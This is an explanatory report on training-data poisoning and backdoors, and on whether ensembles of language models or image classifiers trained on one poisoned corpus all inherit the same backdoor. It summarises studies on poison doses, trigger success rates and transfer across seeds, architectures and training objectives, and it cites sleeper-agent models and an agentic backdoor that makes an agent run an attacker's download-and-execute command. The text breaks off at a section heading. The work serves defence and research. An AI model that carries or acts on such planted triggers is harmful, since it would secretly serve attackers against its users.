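# Training-data poisoning and backdoors shared by every model in an ensemble

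## What are poisoned training data, backdoors and ensembles?

Training-data poisoning means planting material in the text or images an AI model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An ensemble is a group of models that receive the same task, with a rule for comparing, averaging or voting on their answers. Engineers build ensembles partly as a safeguard, because a fault in one model should make it disagree with the others. That safeguard may fail when all the models learned from the same poisoned material.

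In a hypothetical ensemble, five language models vote on every answer. Their developers trained all five on the same corpus of web text, but gave each model a different architecture (the kinds of layers it has and how they connect) and a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in its training run). An outsider planted 250 documents among the many millions in the corpus, and these link one rare string of characters to one unwanted response. When a user's message contains the string, one or two models might give that response and be outvoted, or all five might give it.

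In experiments, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

### How a model learns from a corpus

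A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token likelier. Over a corpus of T tokens, this process pushes down the quantity

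loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gave to token xₜ after the tokens before it. The quantity that training minimises or maximises is the training objective. Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote a document or why, so a planted page changes the weights through the same arithmetic as an encyclopedia article.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train models in stages. They first collect text, filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. An attacker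 could target either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining text comes largely from the open web, while fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible it would be to infiltrate the contractors.

Training involves chance at two main points, when the program draws the starting weights and when it shuffles the documents. The seed fixes both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the seed matters by comparing 50 pretraining runs on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers.

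Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore get the same score while making the different mistakes that an ensemble needs. But these models were small, and some of the disagreement probably came from guessing on questions that were too hard for them.

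### Backdoors, triggers and implanted goals

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a string, a pattern or a situation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, separates backdoors from poisoning attacks that need no further action after training, such as planted messages that make a spam filter reject ordinary mail.

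The first backdoors in neural networks were put in image classifiers in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the customer has kept back. They built three traffic-sign recognisers, each trained on a set that included signs with a small sticker and a false label. On ordinary signs, the three averaged between 87 and 90 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for a clean network. When a stop sign had the sticker, they classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90 percent of the time. All three would very likely have passed the customer's check, because it uses only ordinary signs.

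The attacker in that scenario had a great deal of power, including control over the training settings and even the weights. Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who could only add images to the training set and knew neither the architecture nor the rest of the data. Adding about 50 images to some 600,000 was enough to make a face-recognition network identify people wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person of the attacker's choosing, with an attack success rate above 90 percent. This result is more worrying for ensembles than the earlier one, because an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture cannot have tailored the poison to one design.

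The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave the network one try at each image. The number of tries matters more with language models, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, so ten tries are more likely to produce a bad answer than one. Researchers usually also report how the model performs without the trigger and how it responds to a string that merely resembles the trigger. Souly and colleagues call the second measure near-trigger accuracy. A backdoor that scores well on all three measures is hard to find by ordinary testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to enter it by chance.

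An implanted goal is a planted preference, loyalty or aim that shapes many different outputs. For example, a hidden bias towards one company could affect a model's shopping advice, news summaries and choice of software components. The goal might be active all the time or only when a trigger is present.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reviews a study that manipulated a model's stated beliefs by poisoning 0.1 percent of its pretraining data. It also reviews "sleeper agent" models, which wrote sound code when the prompt gave one year and inserted security flaws when it gave the next. Both were laboratory work, and the report found no hidden triggers in use by real attackers.

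### Why people build ensembles

The oldest reason is accuracy. Separately trained models make partly different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave what became a standard recipe: train M networks, five by default, and average the probabilities they assign to each answer y for an input x,

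p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x).

If the members' errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging the outputs of M members divides the error variance by M, so five networks have a fifth of the error variance of one.

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is itself useful because it can warn that an input is unlike anything in their training data. A single network may give little sign of this, since networks are often confident when wrong, but several networks tend to make different predictions on such an input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the ensemble expressed higher uncertainty on examples from outside the training distribution.

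An ensemble can also outvote a faulty member, which is its most important use for security. If five models each err on one answer in ten, independently of one another, a majority of them will err on fewer than one answer in a hundred. PeerGuard, a defence that Reese and colleagues describe, applies a related idea to AI agents. The agents inspect one another's reasoning, and a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its final answer counts as a sign of a possible backdoor.

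The benefit of voting depends on the members not failing together. If all five models get the same tenth of the answers wrong, the vote gets that tenth wrong too and is no more accurate than a single model. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one shared cause defeats several redundant parts at once.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew that members have to differ. They cite an earlier result on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showing that the limit on a forest's error depends on how good the individual trees are and how strongly their predictions correlate. An older way to reduce the correlation is bagging, which gives each member its own random resample of the data, containing only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Bagging made their neural networks worse, so they trained every network on the entire dataset and relied on random starting weights and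 shuffled data for variety. That was a reasonable choice for accuracy, but it also means that every member learns from every planted example.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Besides poisoning the training corpus, an attacker with enough access can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training program or its settings, or by editing the finished weights. Reese and colleagues add that a malicious component in the model's architecture can carry a backdoor regardless of the training data. What a second model would have to share with the first to face the same risk depends on the route.

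| Entry point | What the attacker changes | What a second model must share to be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Some of the documents or images | The same documents or images |
| Training code | The program or its settings | The same code or settings |
| Random numbers | The draws that set the starting weights | The same tampered draws |
| Finished weights | The trained model itself | The same weights, or weights derived from them |
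| Architecture | A component of the network | The same component |

Tampering with random numbers is the attack with the firmest theory behind it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest contractor who runs the agreed algorithm on the client's own data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof covers some simple kinds of network, including some with a single hidden layer, but does not extend to modern language models.

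But an ensemble should protect fairly well against this contractor, because the backdoor comes from a single training run. If the client hired a second, honest contractor to train a model on the same data, that model would not have the backdoor, and the two models should disagree on a triggered input.

Hiring more contractors does not remove poison from the corpus. Goldblum and colleagues describe how an outsider can put corrupted material on the web and wait for automated collectors to pick it up. Every team that trains on the collected text is then exposed, even if its staff are honest and its code is independent. From here on, this report therefore considers only poison that enters through the corpus.

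### Two kinds of failure

A model trained on poisoned data does not necessarily learn the backdoor, and whether the five voting models fail together depends on what kind of failure a backdoor is. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a study of accidental faults, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call some failures structural, meaning that a model does better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer. Doctors had marked the skin around suspicious lesions with surgical ink, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, and the network came to rely on it. Using the ink would also have helped any other network do well on those photographs.

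Other failures arise because the training data don't fully determine how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Many different networks can fit one training set and score equally well on held-out examples, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed decides which of them a developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues varied only such choices in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record systems, then tested the networks under unfamiliar conditions. In every field, networks with matching scores on ordinary tests behaved differently. The effect is large enough to matter for routine claims in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates how much more evidence researchers there need to call one model better than another once they allow for variation between seeds.

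A failure is seed-dependent if it differs between training runs on the same corpus, and data-determined if the corpus produces it in nearly every run. It is not obvious in advance which kind a planted backdoor would be. It could be seed-dependent because a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a web corpus. A network that failed to learn from them would score almost exactly as well on ordinary text, and runs with different seeds tend to diverge when the possible outcomes score about equally. But the planted documents all teach the same response to the trigger, and if the trigger is rare enough, nothing else in the corpus contradicts them, which could make the backdoor data-determined.

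Evidence on ordinary training text slightly supports the second view. In small language models, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the kinds of text that contribute most and least to learning stay highly consistent when only the starting weights change, and perhaps vary somewhat more when the order of the data changes. But that result concerns broad categories of text, which are much larger than a set of 250 documents.

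Researchers can test directly whether a backdoor depends on the random seed or on the data. They can train several models on one poisoned corpus, vary the seed, architecture and training objective, and count how many models respond to the trigger. If the backdoor depends on the seed, some members of an ensemble will answer a triggered input normally, and the disagreement will expose the backdoor. If the data determines it, every model will give the planted answer, so comparing their answers won't reveal the backdoor.

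## Does the same poison take hold whatever the random seed, architecture or size?

The same poison usually takes hold whatever the random seed, architecture or size, provided that the dose is large enough and the planted behaviour is simple. The evidence on seeds and sizes comes from language models and is fairly good. The evidence on architecture comes almost entirely from image classifiers, so it is less certain that language models of different designs would all pick up a backdoor from the same text.

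### Seventy-two poisoned pretraining runs

The main evidence on seeds comes from a pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

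The poison was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is crude, but researchers can measure it in a freshly pretrained model, without first turning the model into an assistant. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, a much larger share of the smallest corpus than of the largest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
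|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

To score a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of picking among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by then. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, all the models ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100 documents,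 the attack failed.

The outcome depended heavily on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the size of the model or the amount of clean text around the poison. The random seed also made little difference. The paper plots the average of the three seeds with a shaded band from the lowest to the highest, but gives no figure for the spread. The match was closest at 500 documents, where the bands for all the configurations overlap during training, so the models also learned the backdoor at about the same stage. Results became more consistent as the models got larger.

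Average perplexity doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, though, because a model could show an average rise of 200 and still continue some of the 300 passages sensibly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that all of these models had the backdoor, but weaker evidence that they would all fail on the same message.

### What 24 successes can rule out

For an ensemble, the useful number is how often a training run fails to pick up the backdoor. At 250 documents there were eight configurations with three seeds each, or 24 runs, and none of them failed. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 24 runs is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

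p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of anything from zero to about 12 percent.

The top of that range would leave an ensemble with some protection. If 12 percent of runs escaped the backdoor, all five members of an ensemble would have it about 54 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent of ensembles, at least one model would be clean, so a rule that flagged any disagreement could detect the backdoor. A majority vote would still nearly always give the attacker's answer, because most members would have the backdoor almost 99 percent of the time. The true escape rate may well be much lower than 12 percent, but 24 runs are too few to show it.

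The calculation also treats the runs as identical trials, but they differed in model size and amount of training text. If the failure rate depends on either, pooling the runs hides it. The 13-billion-parameter model had only three runs at 250 documents, and three successes out of three rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. Adding the 24 successful runs at 500 documents would lower the bound for the pooled runs to about 6 percent, but only by assuming that doubling the number of poisoned documents doesn't change the failure rate. This is a poor assumption, since the attack went from failing to succeeding somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

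Even with these limits, agreement between seeds was much stronger than in the PolyPythias runs, where it was moderate. Here, a few hundred documents among billions of tokens produced the same result every time.

### A second behaviour, and poison that arrives in clumps

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish might be unusually easy to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tested one that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia from its halfway point instead of starting from scratch. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

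This behaviour has a proper attack success rate, with each output counting as one try. Training updates the model's weights after each batch of examples. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often such batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth). Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but when each one contained more poison, the model needed to see more poisoned examples in total for the attack to succeed.

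The researchers guess that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate weight updates, and a densely poisoned batch uses many poisoned examples on a single update. They expect the effect of dense batches to matter little in practice, since poisoned documents scattered across the web would rarely land in the same batch in large numbers.

With different random seeds, each member of an ensemble would train on the 250 poisoned documents at different points. But any random shuffle of a web-sized corpus spreads them thinly through training. If the Pythia results carry over to full training runs, the poison should work about as well whichever shuffle is used.

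The stage of training also mattered little. The researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of a 143,000-batch run and trained each on ten wholly poisoned batches. With the same learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update), all three reached a high success rate after about four batches. With Pythia's original learning rates, which are higher early in training, the earliest copy gave noisier results but needed roughly the same amount of poison.

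Each of these tests used three seeds, but its three runs continued from the same saved weights. The tests are a weaker check on the effect of seeds than the 72 models trained from scratch, because the starting weights and much of the data order were already fixed. They mainly show that the earlier result was not specific to gibberish. They also show that a backdoor has little effect on ordinary performance, since a poisoned Pythia's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the original's.

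### Doses at which the outcome is uncertain

There must be doses between 100 and 250 documents at which some runs learn the backdoor and others don't. Souly and colleagues did not pretrain models at those doses, but their fine-tuning experiments, which take much less compute to repeat, suggest what would happen.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With about 30 to 60 poisoned examples, the results varied enough from run to run that the researchers added repeats. Different seeds would help an ensemble most in a range like this, where one member might learn the backdoor and another might not. A defender can't know whether the number of poisoned examples an attacker uses falls within that range.

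The position of the band also depends on the training settings. Cutting the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples can also matter when the poison isn't mixed in evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they came before the clean examples, but not after. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

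The fine-tuning work also comes closest to comparing two different language models. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in both Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples to reach a high success rate. They could not tell whether this was due to the model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The difference means that the same small set of poisoned examples could plant the backdoor in one model but not in another.

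### Seeds matter more for harder behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found far larger differences between seeds. Their attack was meant to make a command-line AI agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's code. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, and the later training that turned the models into agents used clean data. The researchers trained three sizes of one design, Qwen3, on the same clean corpus, with three seeds for each size.

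The table gives the results for the more effective of two triggers. In the middle column, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. In the right-hand column, each try counts separately.

| Parameters | Success in 32 tries, lowest and highest seed | Success per single try, lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.0% and 1.7% |
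| 1.7 billion | 24.4% and 83.5% | 1.5% and 25.7% |
| 4 billion | 87.9% and 96.7% | 37.2% and 61.8% |

The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and the gap between seeds was widest in mid-sized ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, an agent trained with one seed produced the command for a quarter of the triggered prompts, while an agent trained with another did so for more than four fifths. The poison caused this behavior, since models trained without it never produced the command.

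The dose cannot explain the spread between models. By the researchers' figures, 0.1 percent of this corpus is around 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the number that was enough to plant a backdoor producing gibberish. A likelier explanation is that these models had to do more than link a trigger to a response. The poisoned documents never showed the chat format that the finished agents used, so each model had to apply what it had learned in an unfamiliar setting. D'Amour and colleagues found that this sort of behaviour differs between networks with matching scores on ordinary tests.

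The results from earlier in training fit this explanation. Immediately after pretraining, before the models had learned the chat format, Hu and colleagues tested the three 4-billion-parameter models with the same trigger and 32 tries. One model scored 85 percent and the other two scored less than 5 percent. After fine-tuning on clean examples of the format, all three scored between 84 and 98 percent. All three had evidently learned the backdoor from the corpus, but at first they differed in whether they used it in a format they had not yet seen.

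So a backdoor can depend partly on the data and partly on the seed. Nearly every model learns the link between trigger and response from the corpus, but the seed affects how readily a model acts on that link in new circumstances. The difference between seeds may shrink in larger models, as it did in the 4-billion-parameter agents here, but three seeds per size is a small sample. At lower doses Hu and colleagues could run only one seed, and the smaller dose sometimes worked better. With 32 tries and the less effective trigger, success was 1.4 percent when poison made up 0.0005 percent of the corpus, but 0.8 percent when it made up 0.01 percent. The researchers attribute this to seed noise.

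The single-try column matters for an ensemble because each member normally answers once. Even the largest agents produced the command on at most about 62 percent of single tries. Five such agents could all have the backdoor and still disagree on many triggered requests.

### Image classifiers with different architectures

Image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers have compared many more of their architectures. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tests a defence against backdoors. For comparison, it also reports results for networks trained with no defence, and these serve as an experiment on architecture.

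They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In the simplest attack, they added a small coloured patch to 10 percent of the images and labelled them with a class the attacker chose. They trained networks of three designs: VGG11, a plain stack of layers; MobileNetV2, a compact network built for phones; and DenseNet121, in which each layer also receives the output of many earlier ones. With one try per image, the attack success rate was 99.94 percent on VGG11, 99.62 percent on MobileNetV2 and 100 percent on DenseNet121.

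Zhao and Wressnegger also ran five other attacks on these designs, and all six attacks on two further designs, for a total of 30 combinations of attack and architecture on CIFAR-10. The success rate was above 98 percent in 29 of them and 94 percent in the other. An ensemble of these five networks would have given almost no protection against any of the six attacks.

This is about as clear as such results get, but most of the attacks poisoned a tenth of the training set. Almost any network would learn the pattern at that dose, so the results are little evidence about smaller ones. The paper gives a single figure for each combination and doesn't report how much results varied between seeds. All five designs are also convolutional networks, which use small sliding filters to detect local patterns, so they are more alike than their names suggest.

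*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020), an earlier comparison with less poison, found much more variation. It tested three other convolutional designs on photographs of flowers, about 2 percent of them poisoned. With a black square as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 75 percent of images for ResNet-50, 65 percent for NasNet and 33 percent for NasNet-Mobile. On CIFAR-10, with about 1 percent of the images poisoned, the same trigger succeeded on 74 percent for both ResNet-50 and NasNet and 67 percent for NasNet-Mobile. The gap was widest when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, which succeeded on 55 percent for ResNet-50, 16 percent for NasNet-Mobile and 6 percent for NasNet.

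An ensemble would have given some protection here, because NasNet-Mobile would have given a different answer from the planted one on about two thirds of the flower photographs. But it was also the least accurate of the three on clean flower photographs, by about five percentage points, so the developer would have given up some accuracy for that protection.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different doses of poison and trained their networks differently. Truong and colleagues used between a tenth and a fifth as much poison. They also started from networks already trained on a large, clean set of photographs, and stopped training once accuracy on held-out images no longer improved, which took ResNet-50 about 15 passes through the data on average. Little poison and short training may have left these networks in the uncertain band, where the architecture can decide whether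 the poison takes hold. Some of the variation may also be noise, because the researchers ran each combination of trigger, architecture and target class only once.

### Poison tuned to one network

Most of these backdoors link a trigger to an answer through a simple pattern, which any network that fits the data well can learn, whatever its design. In another line of work, mostly from 2020, the attacker uses a particular network to compute the poison. The attacker slightly changes some training images, which still look normal and keep their correct labels, so that a network trained on them will misclassify one chosen photograph. This poison has no trigger or simple rule for another network to learn, so there is much less reason to expect it to transfer.

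In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that poison computed on one network overfitted to that network's weights and failed even on networks of the same architecture with new random weights. To make it work across seeds, they had to compute it on 24 networks at different stages of training. They then altered 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images to make networks mistake a particular bird for a dog. For each of ten bird photographs they trained six networks with different seeds, and a majority of the 60 networks made the mistake. Across the designs and pairs of classes they tried, success ranged from 40 to 90 percent, and in most of these settings the poison failed on many seeds.

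Poison transferred unevenly between architectures. Huang and colleagues found that poison computed on ResNet20 worked more than 70 percent of the time on two other architectures, but poison computed on one of those, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. They suggest this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. They also uploaded poisoned data to a Google service that trains image classifiers without revealing their architecture. With 0.5 percent of the images altered, the attack worked more than 15 percent of the time.

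In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) developed a more efficient attack of the same kind and tested its transfer more systematically. They again altered 1 percent of CIFAR-10. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 trials.

| Networks used to compute the poison | Tested on ResNet-18 | Tested on MobileNet-V2 | Tested on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
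| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Using different architectures protected against an attacker who had prepared for only one of them. In the first two rows, poison made for ResNet-18 rarely worked on VGG11, and computing it on more copies of ResNet-18 did not help. In the last row, the attacker included VGG11 in the computation, and a single set of altered images worked on all three architectures at rates between 35 and 49 percent.

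The kind of poison also matters. The tuned poison failed on VGG11 92 percent of the time, but Zhao and Wressnegger's plain patch worked on it 99.94 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the patch experiment used ten times as many poisoned images and had a different aim, but dose alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The language-model backdoors described above are all plain patterns, so the patch results are a better guide than the tuned-poison results to how those backdoors would spread across architectures.

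### Language models with different architectures

None of these experiments trained several designs of language model on the same poisoned corpus, which is the test needed for the hypothetical five-model ensemble. Souly and colleagues varied the size of their pretrained models and the amount of training text, but not the basic design. Hu and colleagues used the same clean corpus for three sizes of a single design. The comparison between Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo involved fine-tuning, and the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of architecture.

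Both groups pretrained dense transformers, in which every weight helps to process every token, so their results don't settle what would happen in other kinds of language model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. If it sent the poisoned documents to different sub-networks, each would train on only some of the poison. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, so that summary would have to retain information about the trigger until the response. A diffusion language model fills in many missing words at once, over several rounds, so it doesn't learn by predicting the next word.

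Models would probably all learn a simple pattern, whatever their seed, architecture or size, if the training data contained enough poisoned documents. Training on those documents rewards any model that can detect the trigger and predict what follows, and very different image classifiers learned the patch almost perfectly. But the number of documents needed for reliable learning could differ between designs. If one design needed 200 and another needed 400, an attacker who planted 250 would poison only the first, and comparing the two models would expose the backdoor.

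To measure this, researchers would need to train each design on the same corpus at several doses between 100 and 500 poisoned documents, with enough seeds at each dose to catch the occasional run that escapes the poison. By the same arithmetic as before, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of runs escape would take about 300 runs of one design at one dose, with the poison taking hold in every run. That many runs is out of the question at 13 billion parameters but may be affordable for much smaller models.

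## Does a different training objective or later training remove the backdoor?

A different training objective probably doesn't remove a backdoor that links a simple trigger to a response, although researchers have tested only a few objectives. The effect of later training is harder to predict. It has removed some backdoors almost completely and left others as strong as before, and the outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the later training works against the planted behaviour. This matters because developers could try to make an ensemble's members differ by training them on different objectives, or by training copies of one pretrained model further in different ways.

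### What each objective learns from a poisoned example

Most training objectives measure how well a network predicts one part of an example from another. They differ in which part the network sees.

| Training objective | What the network sees | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | An image | The label that someone gave it |
| Contrastive learning on captioned images | An image and a set of captions | Which caption belongs to the image |
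| Masked-word prediction | A text with some words hidden | The hidden words |
| Next-word prediction | The text so far | The next word |
| Diffusion | An image covered in noise, or a text full of gaps | The original image or text |

If the network sees the trigger and has to predict the planted response, learning the link between them lowers the loss. This applies to every row of the table, and the measured results agree with it where they exist. When the training data contained enough poisoned examples, plain triggers were learned by both the supervised classifiers that Zhao and Wressnegger trained and the next-word models that Souly and colleagues pretrained.

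The main experiment on contrastive learning is in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which trained CLIP, a widely used design that pairs an image network with a text network, on two sets of captioned images from the internet, one with 3 million examples and the other with 15 million. The attacks used false captions in place of the false labels used against a supervised classifier. The paper reports that they worked on both sets, and that none of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images. The poisoned share can be small, as in *CleanCLIP* (2023), a later study of a defence, which put triggers on 1,500 images from the same 3-million-example set, or about 0.05 percent of it.

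These studies did not test masked-word prediction or diffusion. A masked-word model might need more poisoned documents than a next-word model. A common setting hides only about 15 percent of the words in a text, so on each pass the model would learn to predict about that share of the planted response, while a next-word model would learn to predict all of it. The visible words would also help the model predict the hidden ones, so it would rely less on the trigger. Both effects could change the number of poisoned documents needed to plant the backdoor, but neither is a reason to think that a large enough number would fail.

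A different training objective most clearly prevents a backdoor when it never uses the poisoned part of the data. If an attacker has changed only the labels, a network that learns from the images alone cannot link the trigger to a false label. But such a network usually needs some labelled examples before it can work as a classifier, and those examples could be poisoned.

### Poison tuned to one training objective

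The evidence on how objectives differ is better for a different kind of attack, which has no trigger and ruins a model's accuracy on all inputs. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) slightly changed every training image in CIFAR-10 and then trained networks of a single design, ResNet-18, in six ways. Two of these were ordinary supervised classification and supervised contrastive learning, which uses the labels to decide which images should have similar internal representations. The other four (SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and SimSiam) use no labels and learn mainly by giving two altered copies of the same image similar representations.

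The table shows accuracy on clean test images, so a low figure means that the poison worked.

| Poison computed for | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Supervised training | 18.5% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| SimCLR | 93.8% | 94.2% | 38.7% | 87.3% | 78.7% | 39.1% |
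| Supervised and contrastive training | 37.3% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.6% |

Poison made for supervised training ruined the supervised network and barely affected the other five. Poison made for SimCLR had no effect on the supervised network and worked poorly on some of the other contrastive methods. Liu and colleagues think the two kinds of poison work through different mechanisms. In supervised training, the added pattern is a shortcut to the label, so the network learns the pattern instead of the object. Contrastive training on images alone never uses the label, so the shortcut helps little.

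For the last row, the researchers computed the poison on both kinds of training in turn, and no training method got above 42 percent accuracy. The same poison also transferred to four other architectures, where the best accuracy from any training method was 45 percent.

As with the architectures that Geiping and colleagues compared, variety gave much less protection against an attacker who had prepared for it. The result is only an analogy for backdoors, though. Accuracy recovered sharply once some of the images were clean, so the attack needs control of the whole training set, which an outsider who plants a few hundred documents doesn't have. The attackers also tuned this poison to particular computations, which a plain trigger doesn't require. Mixing supervised and contrastive image models in an ensemble would probably give some protection against tuned poison but little against a plain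 backdoor.

### Models that estimate what is true

A next-word predictor learns what people write, whether or not it is true. A different kind of model would estimate the probability that a statement is true, and would treat each document only as evidence that somebody wrote what it says. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, have proposed roughly this kind of AI, which they call Scientist AI.

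Whether such a model would inherit a planted claim depends on how it reasons about authors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, given a set of documents, are

posterior odds = prior odds × P(documents | claim true) / P(documents | claim false).

Suppose the prior odds of a claim are one in a million, and a document asserting it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. A model that treats each document as independent evidence doubles the odds each time. Twenty documents then bring the claim to about even odds, and 250 make it nearly certain. A model that infers that one person wrote all 250 should only about double the odds in total, to roughly two in a million.

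So this objective could protect against planted claims, but only if the model notices that the documents have a common source. Several such models trained on one corpus would have the same clues about who wrote what, so the same planted claims might well fool all of them.

A backdoor is harder to guard against than a false claim. In a poisoned corpus, a certain response really does follow the trigger, so a model that predicts documents accurately should learn that pattern. To be protected, the model would have to keep this fact about documents separate from its own answers. Training might not keep them separate, since the model would still be a neural network that learned by adjusting its weights.

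Ordinary next-word training doesn't remove the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' main attack, the poisoned documents stated the link between the trigger and the harmful command as fact, and the finished agents acted on it. All the language-model experiments discussed here used next-word predictors, so they don't test Bengio's proposal, and the case for it rests on argument.

### A backdoor that survived three more stages of training

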